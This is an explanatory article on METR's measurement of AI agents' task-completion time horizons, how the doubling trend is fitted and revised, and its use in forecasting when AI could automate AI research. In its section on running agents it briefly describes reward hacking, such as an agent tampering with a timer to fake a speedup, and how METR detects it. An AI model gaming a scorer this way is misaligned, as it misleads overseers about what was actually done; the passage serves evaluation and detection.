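# METR's task-horizon trend as a basis for short AI timelines

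## The finding and the forecasting question it was used to answer

METR's task-horizon trend is the growth in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months or less. Many AI safety researchers now start from this trend when they estimate how soon AI will be able to take over AI research.

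METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. It has also piloted risk assessments with several of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

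### What a time horizon measures

In one task from the 2025 paper, a skilled person takes about nine minutes to find and fix a bug in the input files of a program that simulates the motion of molecules. Another task takes eight hours and involves writing custom code for graphics processors to make a tool that replays financial trades run thirty times faster, while keeping all its functions.

METR's announcement of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reports that the best agents of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than four minutes, and less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's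 leading model at the time, and two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Two seconds is roughly the time a programmer needs to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, explains that when agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people, because they often write in one go what a programmer would write in several attempts and have less to look up. So an agent might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. An agent that runs all night does not necessarily have an eight-hour horizon. Nor does solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row give an agent a thousand-hour horizon, since that work could be split among a thousand people.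 Confusing the two measures is common enough that one of the paper's main authors put it first in a list of corrections that METR (2026) published.

In early 2025, models outscored experts on most exam-style questions but could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR had this puzzle in mind when it chose to measure task length. Its explanation was that agents had more trouble stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single action. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview with Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that test designers had usually made tests harder by finding questions that fewer and fewer people could answer. METR instead timed people who already had the relevant expertise, to remove expertise from the measure and get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires.

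Filan objected that measuring tasks by how long they take people may group together very different kinds of difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, as does solving an easy differential equation for someone who knows how. Rein accepted that difficulty for people is a dimension worth measuring, and called his own account of what the horizon captures speculative.

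The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein's reasons for this choice were partly practical, since a program can check whether code works but can't easily check whether a story is good. These are also the skills an AI would need to do AI research, which makes the finding relevant to the forecasting question.

### Why the date matters

A "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as probabilities spread over years. Safety researchers give special attention to when AI will be able to do AI research without people, because this could start a feedback loop. Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) breaks the loop into stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, which raises the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. The task-horizon trend bears on how soon AI will fully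 automate AI research. Davidson separates this from the question of whether progress would then accelerate until it reached AI far beyond human ability, which depends on how strong each stage is.

What people can usefully do depends on whether the answer is two years or twenty. In twenty years, researchers could test several generations of methods for keeping AI systems under control, and legislatures could pass rules, see where they fail and amend them. With only two years, they would have to rely on methods that already exist in some form, at the companies that already lead. The answer also matters to a student deciding whether to begin a doctorate. METR worries that events could move too fast for people to respond once the danger is obvious, so it wants evidence that gives warning beforehand.

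By late 2026 the feedback was being studied as well as forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), summarises its main conclusion as being that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

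Some readers drew stronger conclusions from the assessment than others. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Davidson shortened his timelines considerably but raised his expectation of runaway acceleration only moderately, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the feedback loop later.

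### How researchers forecast AI before 2025

Polling experts is the oldest of the methods that the trend replaced. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most respondents to a survey Michie published in 1973 thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median estimate for when "high-level machine intelligence" would have an even chance of existing was about 2040 to 2050. The 352 machine-learning researchers who answered the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) were given a stricter definition of that phrase, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

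Later surveys kept the definition, so their answers can be compared. The year by which respondents collectively gave even odds was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that it was 2047 in the 2023 survey. Respondents had evidently changed their minds, but an outsider can't check the reasoning behind an aggregate of opinions, or work out which of next year's results should move the date again.

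In 2020, Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, using a calculation that became known as Bio Anchors. She estimated how fast the computing power available for training AI was growing, and allowed for algorithms that make better use of it. She then made several guesses at how much computing power a transformative AI would need. One was based on the human brain, and another on all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. She compared a weighted average of these guesses with the growth in available computing power and arrived at a date in the 2050s.

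*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, revisited the forecast six years later and found much of the model sound but the date about twenty years too late. Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which she had put little work into and which was far too low. In the model, effective computing power grew 3.6-fold a year, while later data gave 10.7-fold. With corrected growth rates, a 2023 version of the model gives 2030. Better growth data could not fix another weakness, which was that the model tracked the inputs to AI systems, but the amount needed for the kind of AI being forecast would remain a guess until someone built it.

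Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for AI, do measure output, but each covers only a short range of difficulty. A benchmark typically starts out too hard for every model, and within a few years the best models solve nearly all of it, so researchers can no longer use it to distinguish them. To describe progress over a longer period, researchers had to compare one benchmark with the next and judge by eye how much harder the new one was. Rein described this as messy because people come to it with different prior beliefs. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that no existing benchmark had both questions easy enough for GPT-2 and questions hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and placed them all on a single scale based on how long they take humans.

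The idea of such a scale predates the work of Kwa and colleagues. Cotra's 2020 report used a notion of horizon length, and in 2023 Richard Ngo proposed rating general AI by how long it could outperform most experts at most tasks. Kwa and colleagues added measurements of actual models going back six years.

### The straight line on the chart

METR's best-known chart plots time horizons against release dates on a logarithmic vertical scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two, because each is a doubling. On an ordinary scale, the second step would be 60 times as tall as the first.

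A logarithmic scale is necessary because the task horizons span a factor of 1,500, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a linear chart ten centimetres high, with 50 minutes at the top, GPT-2 would sit less than a tenth of a millimetre above the axis. A model halfway along the six years, at a little over a minute, would be less than three millimetres above it. Nearly all the visible growth would fall in the last year or two, and nobody could see whether the earlier growth had been steady.

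In symbols, if the horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ *h*(*t*) = log₂ *h*₀ + *t*/*D*.

The right-hand side is a straight line in *t* with slope 1/*D*. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upwards means the doubling time is shrinking. The two end points give a rough estimate of *D*. They differ by a factor of 1,500, or about 10.6 doublings, over 72 months, which is one doubling every 6.8 months. METR's fit to all the models gives about seven months.

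The same equation explains much of METR's confidence in the trend. Suppose that every horizon on the chart is ten times too long, perhaps because the test tasks are tidier than real work. Correcting the error lowers the whole line without changing its slope, so agents reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, a delay of only about two years at seven months per doubling. This holds only if the error is the same for short and long tasks. An error that grows with task length changes the slope, and the delay then gets longer the further ahead one looks.

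### From timed tasks to a date

A forecast from the trend has six steps, each of which relies on the one before:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR estimates each agent's time horizon from its successes and failures.
3. A line through the horizons of successive leading models gives a doubling time.
4. The forecaster assumes that the doubling will continue, at the same pace or at some other.
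5. The forecaster chooses a threshold, meaning a horizon long enough for the ability in question.
6. The date on which the line crosses the threshold is the forecast.

The 2025 paper goes through all six. It sets the threshold at one month of human work (167 working hours), partly because a new employee takes about that long to learn a job well enough to become useful. That is 200 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, or a little over seven and a half doublings. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach one month in the summer of 2029, about four and a half years after the model's release in February 2025. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of late 2028 to early 2031, and the revised version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), has a central estimate of mid-2029.

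Steps four and five leave the forecaster considerable freedom in choosing the doubling time and the threshold. With a doubling time of four months instead of seven, the one-month threshold falls in autumn 2027. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* notes that METR has also suggested that a horizon of only tens of hours may be enough to automate a substantial part of AI research. A 40-hour threshold with the seven-month doubling time gives a date of spring 2028, more than a year earlier than the one-month threshold gives at the same rate. The published range doesn't account for either choice. It reflects the limited number of tasks and models, the variation between runs and some choices of statistical method, while Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to the differences between their tasks and real work.

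## How METR measures time horizons and fits the trend

METR fits one curve to estimate each agent's time horizon and another to estimate the doubling time. Both fits need a set of tasks with known human completion times, and METR has revised its set twice. TH1 dates from March 2025, TH1.1 from January 2026, and TH2, which has much longer tasks, from November 2026.

### Where the tasks come from

TH1 has 170 tasks from three sources. The largest, with 97 tasks, is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of software problems that take people between one minute and 30 hours. One of them, which takes a little under an hour, is to work out from example files how to convert one data format into another, then write a program that does the conversion. RE-Bench supplies seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, each eight hours long. The remaining 66 tasks, which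 METR calls Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds.

METR wrote the 66 short tasks for the 2025 paper because it needed tasks easy enough to measure models from before 2023. The early part of the trend, including GPT-2's two-second horizon, therefore depends almost entirely on tasks that a programmer finishes in under half a minute, while the later part depends on quite different tasks.

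Kwa and colleagues relate task lengths to ordinary programming work. Tasks under a minute mostly test knowledge. Ten minutes is long enough for the easiest meaningful step in a real project, such as setting up a common open-source package. The smallest jobs that someone might pay for separately take about an hour, and an eight-hour task can be a valuable software project.

A program scores every task, so METR can run many attempts without anyone judging the results. Many tasks have a plain pass or fail. Others give a number, such as how fast a program runs, and METR has to choose a passing score. In HCAST this is the score that the human testers were trying to reach. In RE-Bench it is the average score of human experts whose attempts lasted between seven and nine hours, about a working day.

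### Timing people

METR pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. For TH1, they made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

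These people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or about half, compared with 236 of 249 attempts at the short tasks. METR excludes the failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of one times four), whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Taking a geometric mean amounts to averaging the logarithms of the times, which suits a method that works in doublings, and it limits the influence of one very slow attempt.

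METR had no timed attempts to use for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated how long a human would take. In its methods notes, METR also mentions substituting the time someone took to complete a task while testing that it worked properly.

The testers are new to the project behind each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in a familiar job. Outside analysts have questioned several of these choices, including the decision to leave out failed attempts.

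### Running the agents

METR connects each model to a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer, returns the results and repeats this until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text. Staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The candidate scaffolds include general-purpose ones, such as ReAct and Triframe, and the AI companies' own coding products, such as Claude Code and Codex.

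The measurement uses a separate, larger set of tasks. METR launches six independent runs on each task (the 2025 paper used eight), or roughly a thousand runs per model. These could in principle finish in a day, but they usually take at least a week or two because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check the runs.

The checks are meant partly to catch cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent asked to make a program faster might, for example, tamper with the timer instead, and the automatic score would record a success. METR looks for such cases by hand, with keyword searches, and with language models that read the runs. Several human reviewers then examine each suspicious run and decide whether to change its score. METR also checks that the agent had a large enough allowance of text to finish its work, since an agent that runs out partway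 would look less capable than it is.

Some of the tasks are closely related, so a model that can solve one will probably solve the others. Without an adjustment, a large family of similar tasks would dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of nine, each task gets a weight of one third, so the whole family counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

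METR doesn't measure every important model, because it has limited staff and prioritizes measurements that feed into assessments of AI risk. After its May 2026 additions, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a horizon. A gap on the chart between two leading models may therefore reflect which models METR had time to test.

### From successes and failures to a horizon

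For each agent METR now has a success rate on every task and a human time for every task. It fits a logistic curve to these, which is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The curve has a simple form in terms of log-odds. If *p* is the probability of success, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. For a task with a human time of *m* minutes, the fitted equation is

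ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* − *b* × log₂ *m*

The number *a* is the agent's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the 50% horizon:

*h*₅₀ = 2^(*a*/*b*)

At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore

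*h*₈₀ = 2^((*a* − 1.386)/*b*) = *h*₅₀ / 2^(1.386/*b*)

The gap between the two horizons depends only on *b* and shrinks as the curve gets steeper.

METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, can be used to calculate *a* and *b*. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the figures at release as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings. The log-odds fall by 1.386 over those doublings, so *b* is about 0.56. Since *a* equals *b* times the base-2 logarithm of 137 minutes, *a* is about 4.

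These two numbers determine GPT-5's predicted success rate on a task of any length, which is about 95% for a four-minute task, 66% for a one-hour task and 26% for an eight-hour task. Each doubling in task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.57. If the curve were twice as steep and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 80% horizon would be almost an hour instead of 25 minutes.

The same curve implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute for GPT-5, about 280 times shorter than its 50% horizon. METR doesn't report horizons at that level of reliability. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a single broken task among them could change the result substantially. The estimated gap still matters to anyone who needs an agent to be right almost every time.

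An agent's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on each task of that length. METR found that, among tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Whether GPT-5 will complete a two-hour task therefore depends in large part on which task it gets.

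Item response theory, used in educational testing, has a similar equation but estimates each question's difficulty from who gets it right. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance from its human time, so the result is in minutes and hours. This assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without that assumption. Human time does predict success fairly well overall. When Kwa and colleagues regressed the models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time, it explained about 80% of the variation. They also saw success rates jump between the SWAA tasks, which all take under a minute, and the HCAST tasks, which all take longer. A single smooth curve would have no such jump.

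### How uncertain one horizon is

METR calculates a 95% interval for each horizon using a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary if the data had come out differently. It draws task families at random from the real ones, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same for the tasks within each family and the runs on each task, and fits the curve again. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

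The intervals are wide. METR's interval for GPT-5 on TH1 runs from 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes. Most of this width arises because tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI, so a different set of two-hour tasks might have been much easier or much harder.

Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. A set of tasks that happens to be unusually easy or hard therefore tends to move all the horizons up or down together, which changes the height of the trend line more than its slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the doubling time than in any particular model's horizon.

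### The line through the models

The second fit is an ordinary linear regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the date the developer first announced the model. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the nearest models still available and plotted them at the originals' release dates.

The revised version of the 2025 paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, based on twelve leading models released between 2019 and 2025. This means time horizons grow 3.4-fold per year, with an interval of 2.9-fold to 4.6-fold.

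Kwa and colleagues tested whether the doubling time depended on their method. It changed little when they removed the family weights, altered the other settings of the logistic fit, or used a different form of regression. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at about the same rate, every 204 days. They also fitted a line to only the 2023 to 2025 models, without the SWAA tasks, and extended it backwards. This line was about 20% steeper than the full one but still agreed with the earlier horizons. That agreement is evidence that the long trend isn't simply a result of combining very short tasks with longer ones.

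METR also compared the exponential with two other curves, using models released up to March 2025. In a linear trend, the horizon gains the same number of minutes each month. In a hyperbolic trend, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite on a specific date. The exponential fitted much better than either.

A rough calculation for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows why the linear trend does so badly. A straight line from two seconds in February 2019 to 50 minutes in February 2025 would put GPT-4's time horizon at 34 minutes. Steady doubling between the same two points would put it at about five minutes, and METR's TH1 estimate is 5.4 minutes.

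METR rejected a fourth candidate, growth that starts exponentially and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. The first half of such a curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. If the data cover only that half, tiny changes in them can produce very different estimates of the ceiling, so the fit would be almost useless for predicting where growth might stop.

The paper contained signs that growth had sped up. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, lay well above the long-run trend, and Kwa and colleagues put the probability of such a result under that trend at 0.6%. A fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a separate trend for 2024 and 2025 because only seven leading models came out in that period.

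METR got an even shorter doubling time, about 70 days, when it applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. The human times for this benchmark were people's estimates of how long an engineer already familiar with the code would need. When METR's contractors attempted the easiest tasks, they took disproportionately longer than the estimates. If the estimates are too low for easy tasks, weaker models, which solve mainly easy tasks, get horizons that are too short. Progress then looks faster than it was, so the 70-day figure is poor evidence about the true rate.

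### The January 2026 revision

By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of TH1, and only 14 of its tasks took people eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR released TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15. It revised another 53, most often because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the others.

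The release also moved the tests from METR's own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework. Because this change alone could shift the results, METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did somewhat better in Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was 164 minutes in Inspect and 122 in Vivaria, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 270 minutes in Inspect and 289 in Vivaria. METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both systems and found almost identical horizons. It concluded that the new tasks affected the results more than the new software did.

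METR re-estimated 14 models. It didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold, so its full-period trend for TH1.1 borrows their horizons from TH1. The doubling times that METR obtained from the two sets, with 95% intervals where it gave them, were:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
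| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time didn't change, but the recent one became about a fifth shorter. Older models did worse on the new task set and newer ones did better, which makes the trend line steeper. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, although the models themselves hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it describes as a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule.

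The new figure of 131 days falls just inside the TH1 interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance, because the interval indicates how far the doubling time might move if METR replaced every task, and METR kept 155 of the original 170, some with revisions. A fairly modest change to the task set moved the estimate from the middle of the interval almost to its lower end.

The doubling time depends more on the starting year than on the task set. On TH1.1 it is 196 days if the line starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Over two years, these rates multiply the horizon by about 13, 48 and nearly 300. The points since 2019 therefore don't lie on a perfectly straight line, and METR noted that the full-period fit was slightly less linear with the new data. Its comparison of exponential and hyperbolic curves used only models up to March 2025,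 so it can't show which curve better fits the faster growth after that.

### A correction, and the end of the scale

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when there is little data to constrain it. Too strong a penalty makes a logistic curve too shallow. For a model that succeeds on most of the tasks, a shallow curve falls to 50% only at task lengths well beyond most of the data, so the model's estimated horizon is too long. The strongest models are most prone to this error.

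*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous AI systems, cites METR's figures from that month for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TH1, which were about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is close to the earlier estimate of 56 minutes. It is less than three times the 80% horizon, whereas the 2025 paper found ratios of four to six. A weaker penalty would produce this change by making the curve steeper.

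The table gives METR's 50% horizons, with 95% intervals, for models that were among the best of their time. Only the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 date from after the correction.

| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 sec | Not re-estimated |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3 min) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28 min–1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min–1 h 46 min) |
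| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min–2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min–4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min–8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min–21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not estimated | About 12 h (5.3–66 h) |

The intervals get wider towards the bottom of the table. TH1.1 narrowed them for a while. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its horizon on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. For Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months later, the upper end was more than five times the horizon.

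In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported the Opus 4.6 figures two days after the correction and said she didn't take the specific number literally. The task set had few very long tasks, and many of their human times were estimates. The model could also do nearly everything in the set. To locate the point where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks on both sides of it, and hardly any were longer than 12 hours. The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or more than fifteen months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

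In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 tasks. The revised task set had reached its limit about four months after its release. When the newest points on the trend chart are the least certain, a forecaster has little basis for judging whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down.

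### The November 2026 update

METR had been working on longer tasks since early 2026. Its *February 2026 progress report* explained that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, which was too short for models improving so quickly. On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a set of longer tasks called TH2 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

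For TH2, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. METR also gave models some tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did worse on those than on coding.

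At these lengths, human times are harder to obtain than AI results. Timing a single one-month task the way METR timed the HCAST tasks, with six attempts of which three succeed, would take about 1,000 hours at 167 working hours per attempt. That is two fifths of all the human time that went into TH1, so a set with dozens of such tasks would need many times METR's original effort. Estimates take much less work, but they make the top of the scale depend on someone's opinion of how long the work would take, which is the kind of judgment that timed attempts were meant to replace.

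On the new tasks, the longest horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Both figures come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which attributes them to reporting by The Information. A 40-hour work week is nearly 50 times the horizon METR first estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

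The new rate agrees reasonably well with the old measurements. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the two recent trends on TH1.1: 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 3.6 months gives 40 hours in August. This is weaker confirmation than it might seem, because the interval for Opus 4.6 already included 40 hours. A one-week horizon in late 2026 fits the earlier trend, but horizons several times longer or shorter would also fit it.

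Both news reports state that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure, from the 2025 paper, was about seven months for models since 2019. Four months is close to what METR later found for models since 2023. The doubling time has roughly halved, from about seven months to 3.6, but comparing 3.6 with the news reports' four months could suggest that the rate has barely changed since the first chart.

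Nine days after the update, an outside analyst tested how much the trend depends on METR's human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) treats each human time as uncertain, accounting for the small number of attempts behind it, failed attempts, and tasks that no one completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. The analysis could not test for one possible bias because METR has not released the necessary data. If METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger testers, the human times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

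## Whether the measurement is sound

An error changes the doubling time if it grows with task length or affects new models more than old ones, but not if it changes every horizon by the same factor. Critics have found several problems that could change a horizon by a factor of about two. They have had more trouble showing that the long-run doubling time is wrong, although the faster rate of the past few years is much less certain.

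### The human times

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable timing for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 (about 66) and relied on an expert's estimate instead. These include 26 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

METR (2026) published an analysis of this and other weaknesses by Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with the organisation. He compared how long different people took on the same task, and compared estimates with measured times where METR had both. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, meaning the average over many attempts, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. If METR's figure of eight hours for a task is an estimate, the true length could plausibly be as short as two hours or as long as 32.

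Errors of this size also bias the measurement. Some tasks rank among the longest only because someone overestimated their length, so the longest tasks are on average shorter than estimated. An agent that completes them gets a horizon that is too long.

Barry tried two corrections. When he treated every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%. He also added increasing amounts of random error to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and projected backwards to estimate the horizons with no error. The second correction cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry warned against relying on the exact figure, because the same amount of added error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

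The second correction made little difference to models released before Claude Opus 4.5, so it lowers only the most recent part of the line and has a modest effect on the slope. GPT-4 (March 2023) had a TH1.1 horizon of 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had one of 12 hours, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 gives 7.0 doublings, or one every 5.0 months.

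METR's decision to leave out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, it would have taken them longer than that, and survival analysis, a branch of statistics, can use this partial information. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa of METR explained that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but he accepted that counting their attempts would lengthen the human times. When ErnestScribbler included them in his reanalysis, horizons rose by 28–47%, while the doubling time stayed almost unchanged.

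ErnestScribbler also calculated that if METR's testers as a group differed in speed from typical professionals by as much as one tester differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Some error of this kind is likely, because METR thinks its testers take longer than people who know the project, and Kwa thinks engineers at the leading AI companies would be faster still. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move a forecast date by about eight months if horizons double every seven months, and by about four months if they double every 3.6 months. Kwa has said he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

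ErnestScribbler could not test for bias from stronger testers getting the harder tasks. This bias would make recent models' measured horizons too short, so the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Kwa argues that errors that vary with task length have little effect on the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the human times are right for the shortest tasks and wrong by a factor of two for the longest, the error adds or removes only one doubling in 13. This argument is much weaker over a short period. Kwa reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured, a systematic error in the estimates could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

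Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, the TH1.1 horizon rose from 1 hour to 5 hours 20 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. If an error of a factor of two built up over just that range of task lengths, the real number of doublings would be 1.4 or 3.4, and the doubling time could be as short as two and a half months or as long as six and a half.

### Whether each doubling is the same size

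METR's assumption that every doubling in task length adds equal difficulty for AI would need testing even if the human times were perfect. Nguyen and Fithian tested it with METR's results for 26 AI models. They kept the general form of METR's equation but replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* − *b* × *f*(log₂ *m*)

As before, *p* is the chance of success and *m* is the human time in minutes. The function *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, and it can bend anywhere but never fall. All the AI models share the same *f* and *b*, but each has its own *a*, which represents its ability. If METR's assumption were correct, *f* would be a straight line.

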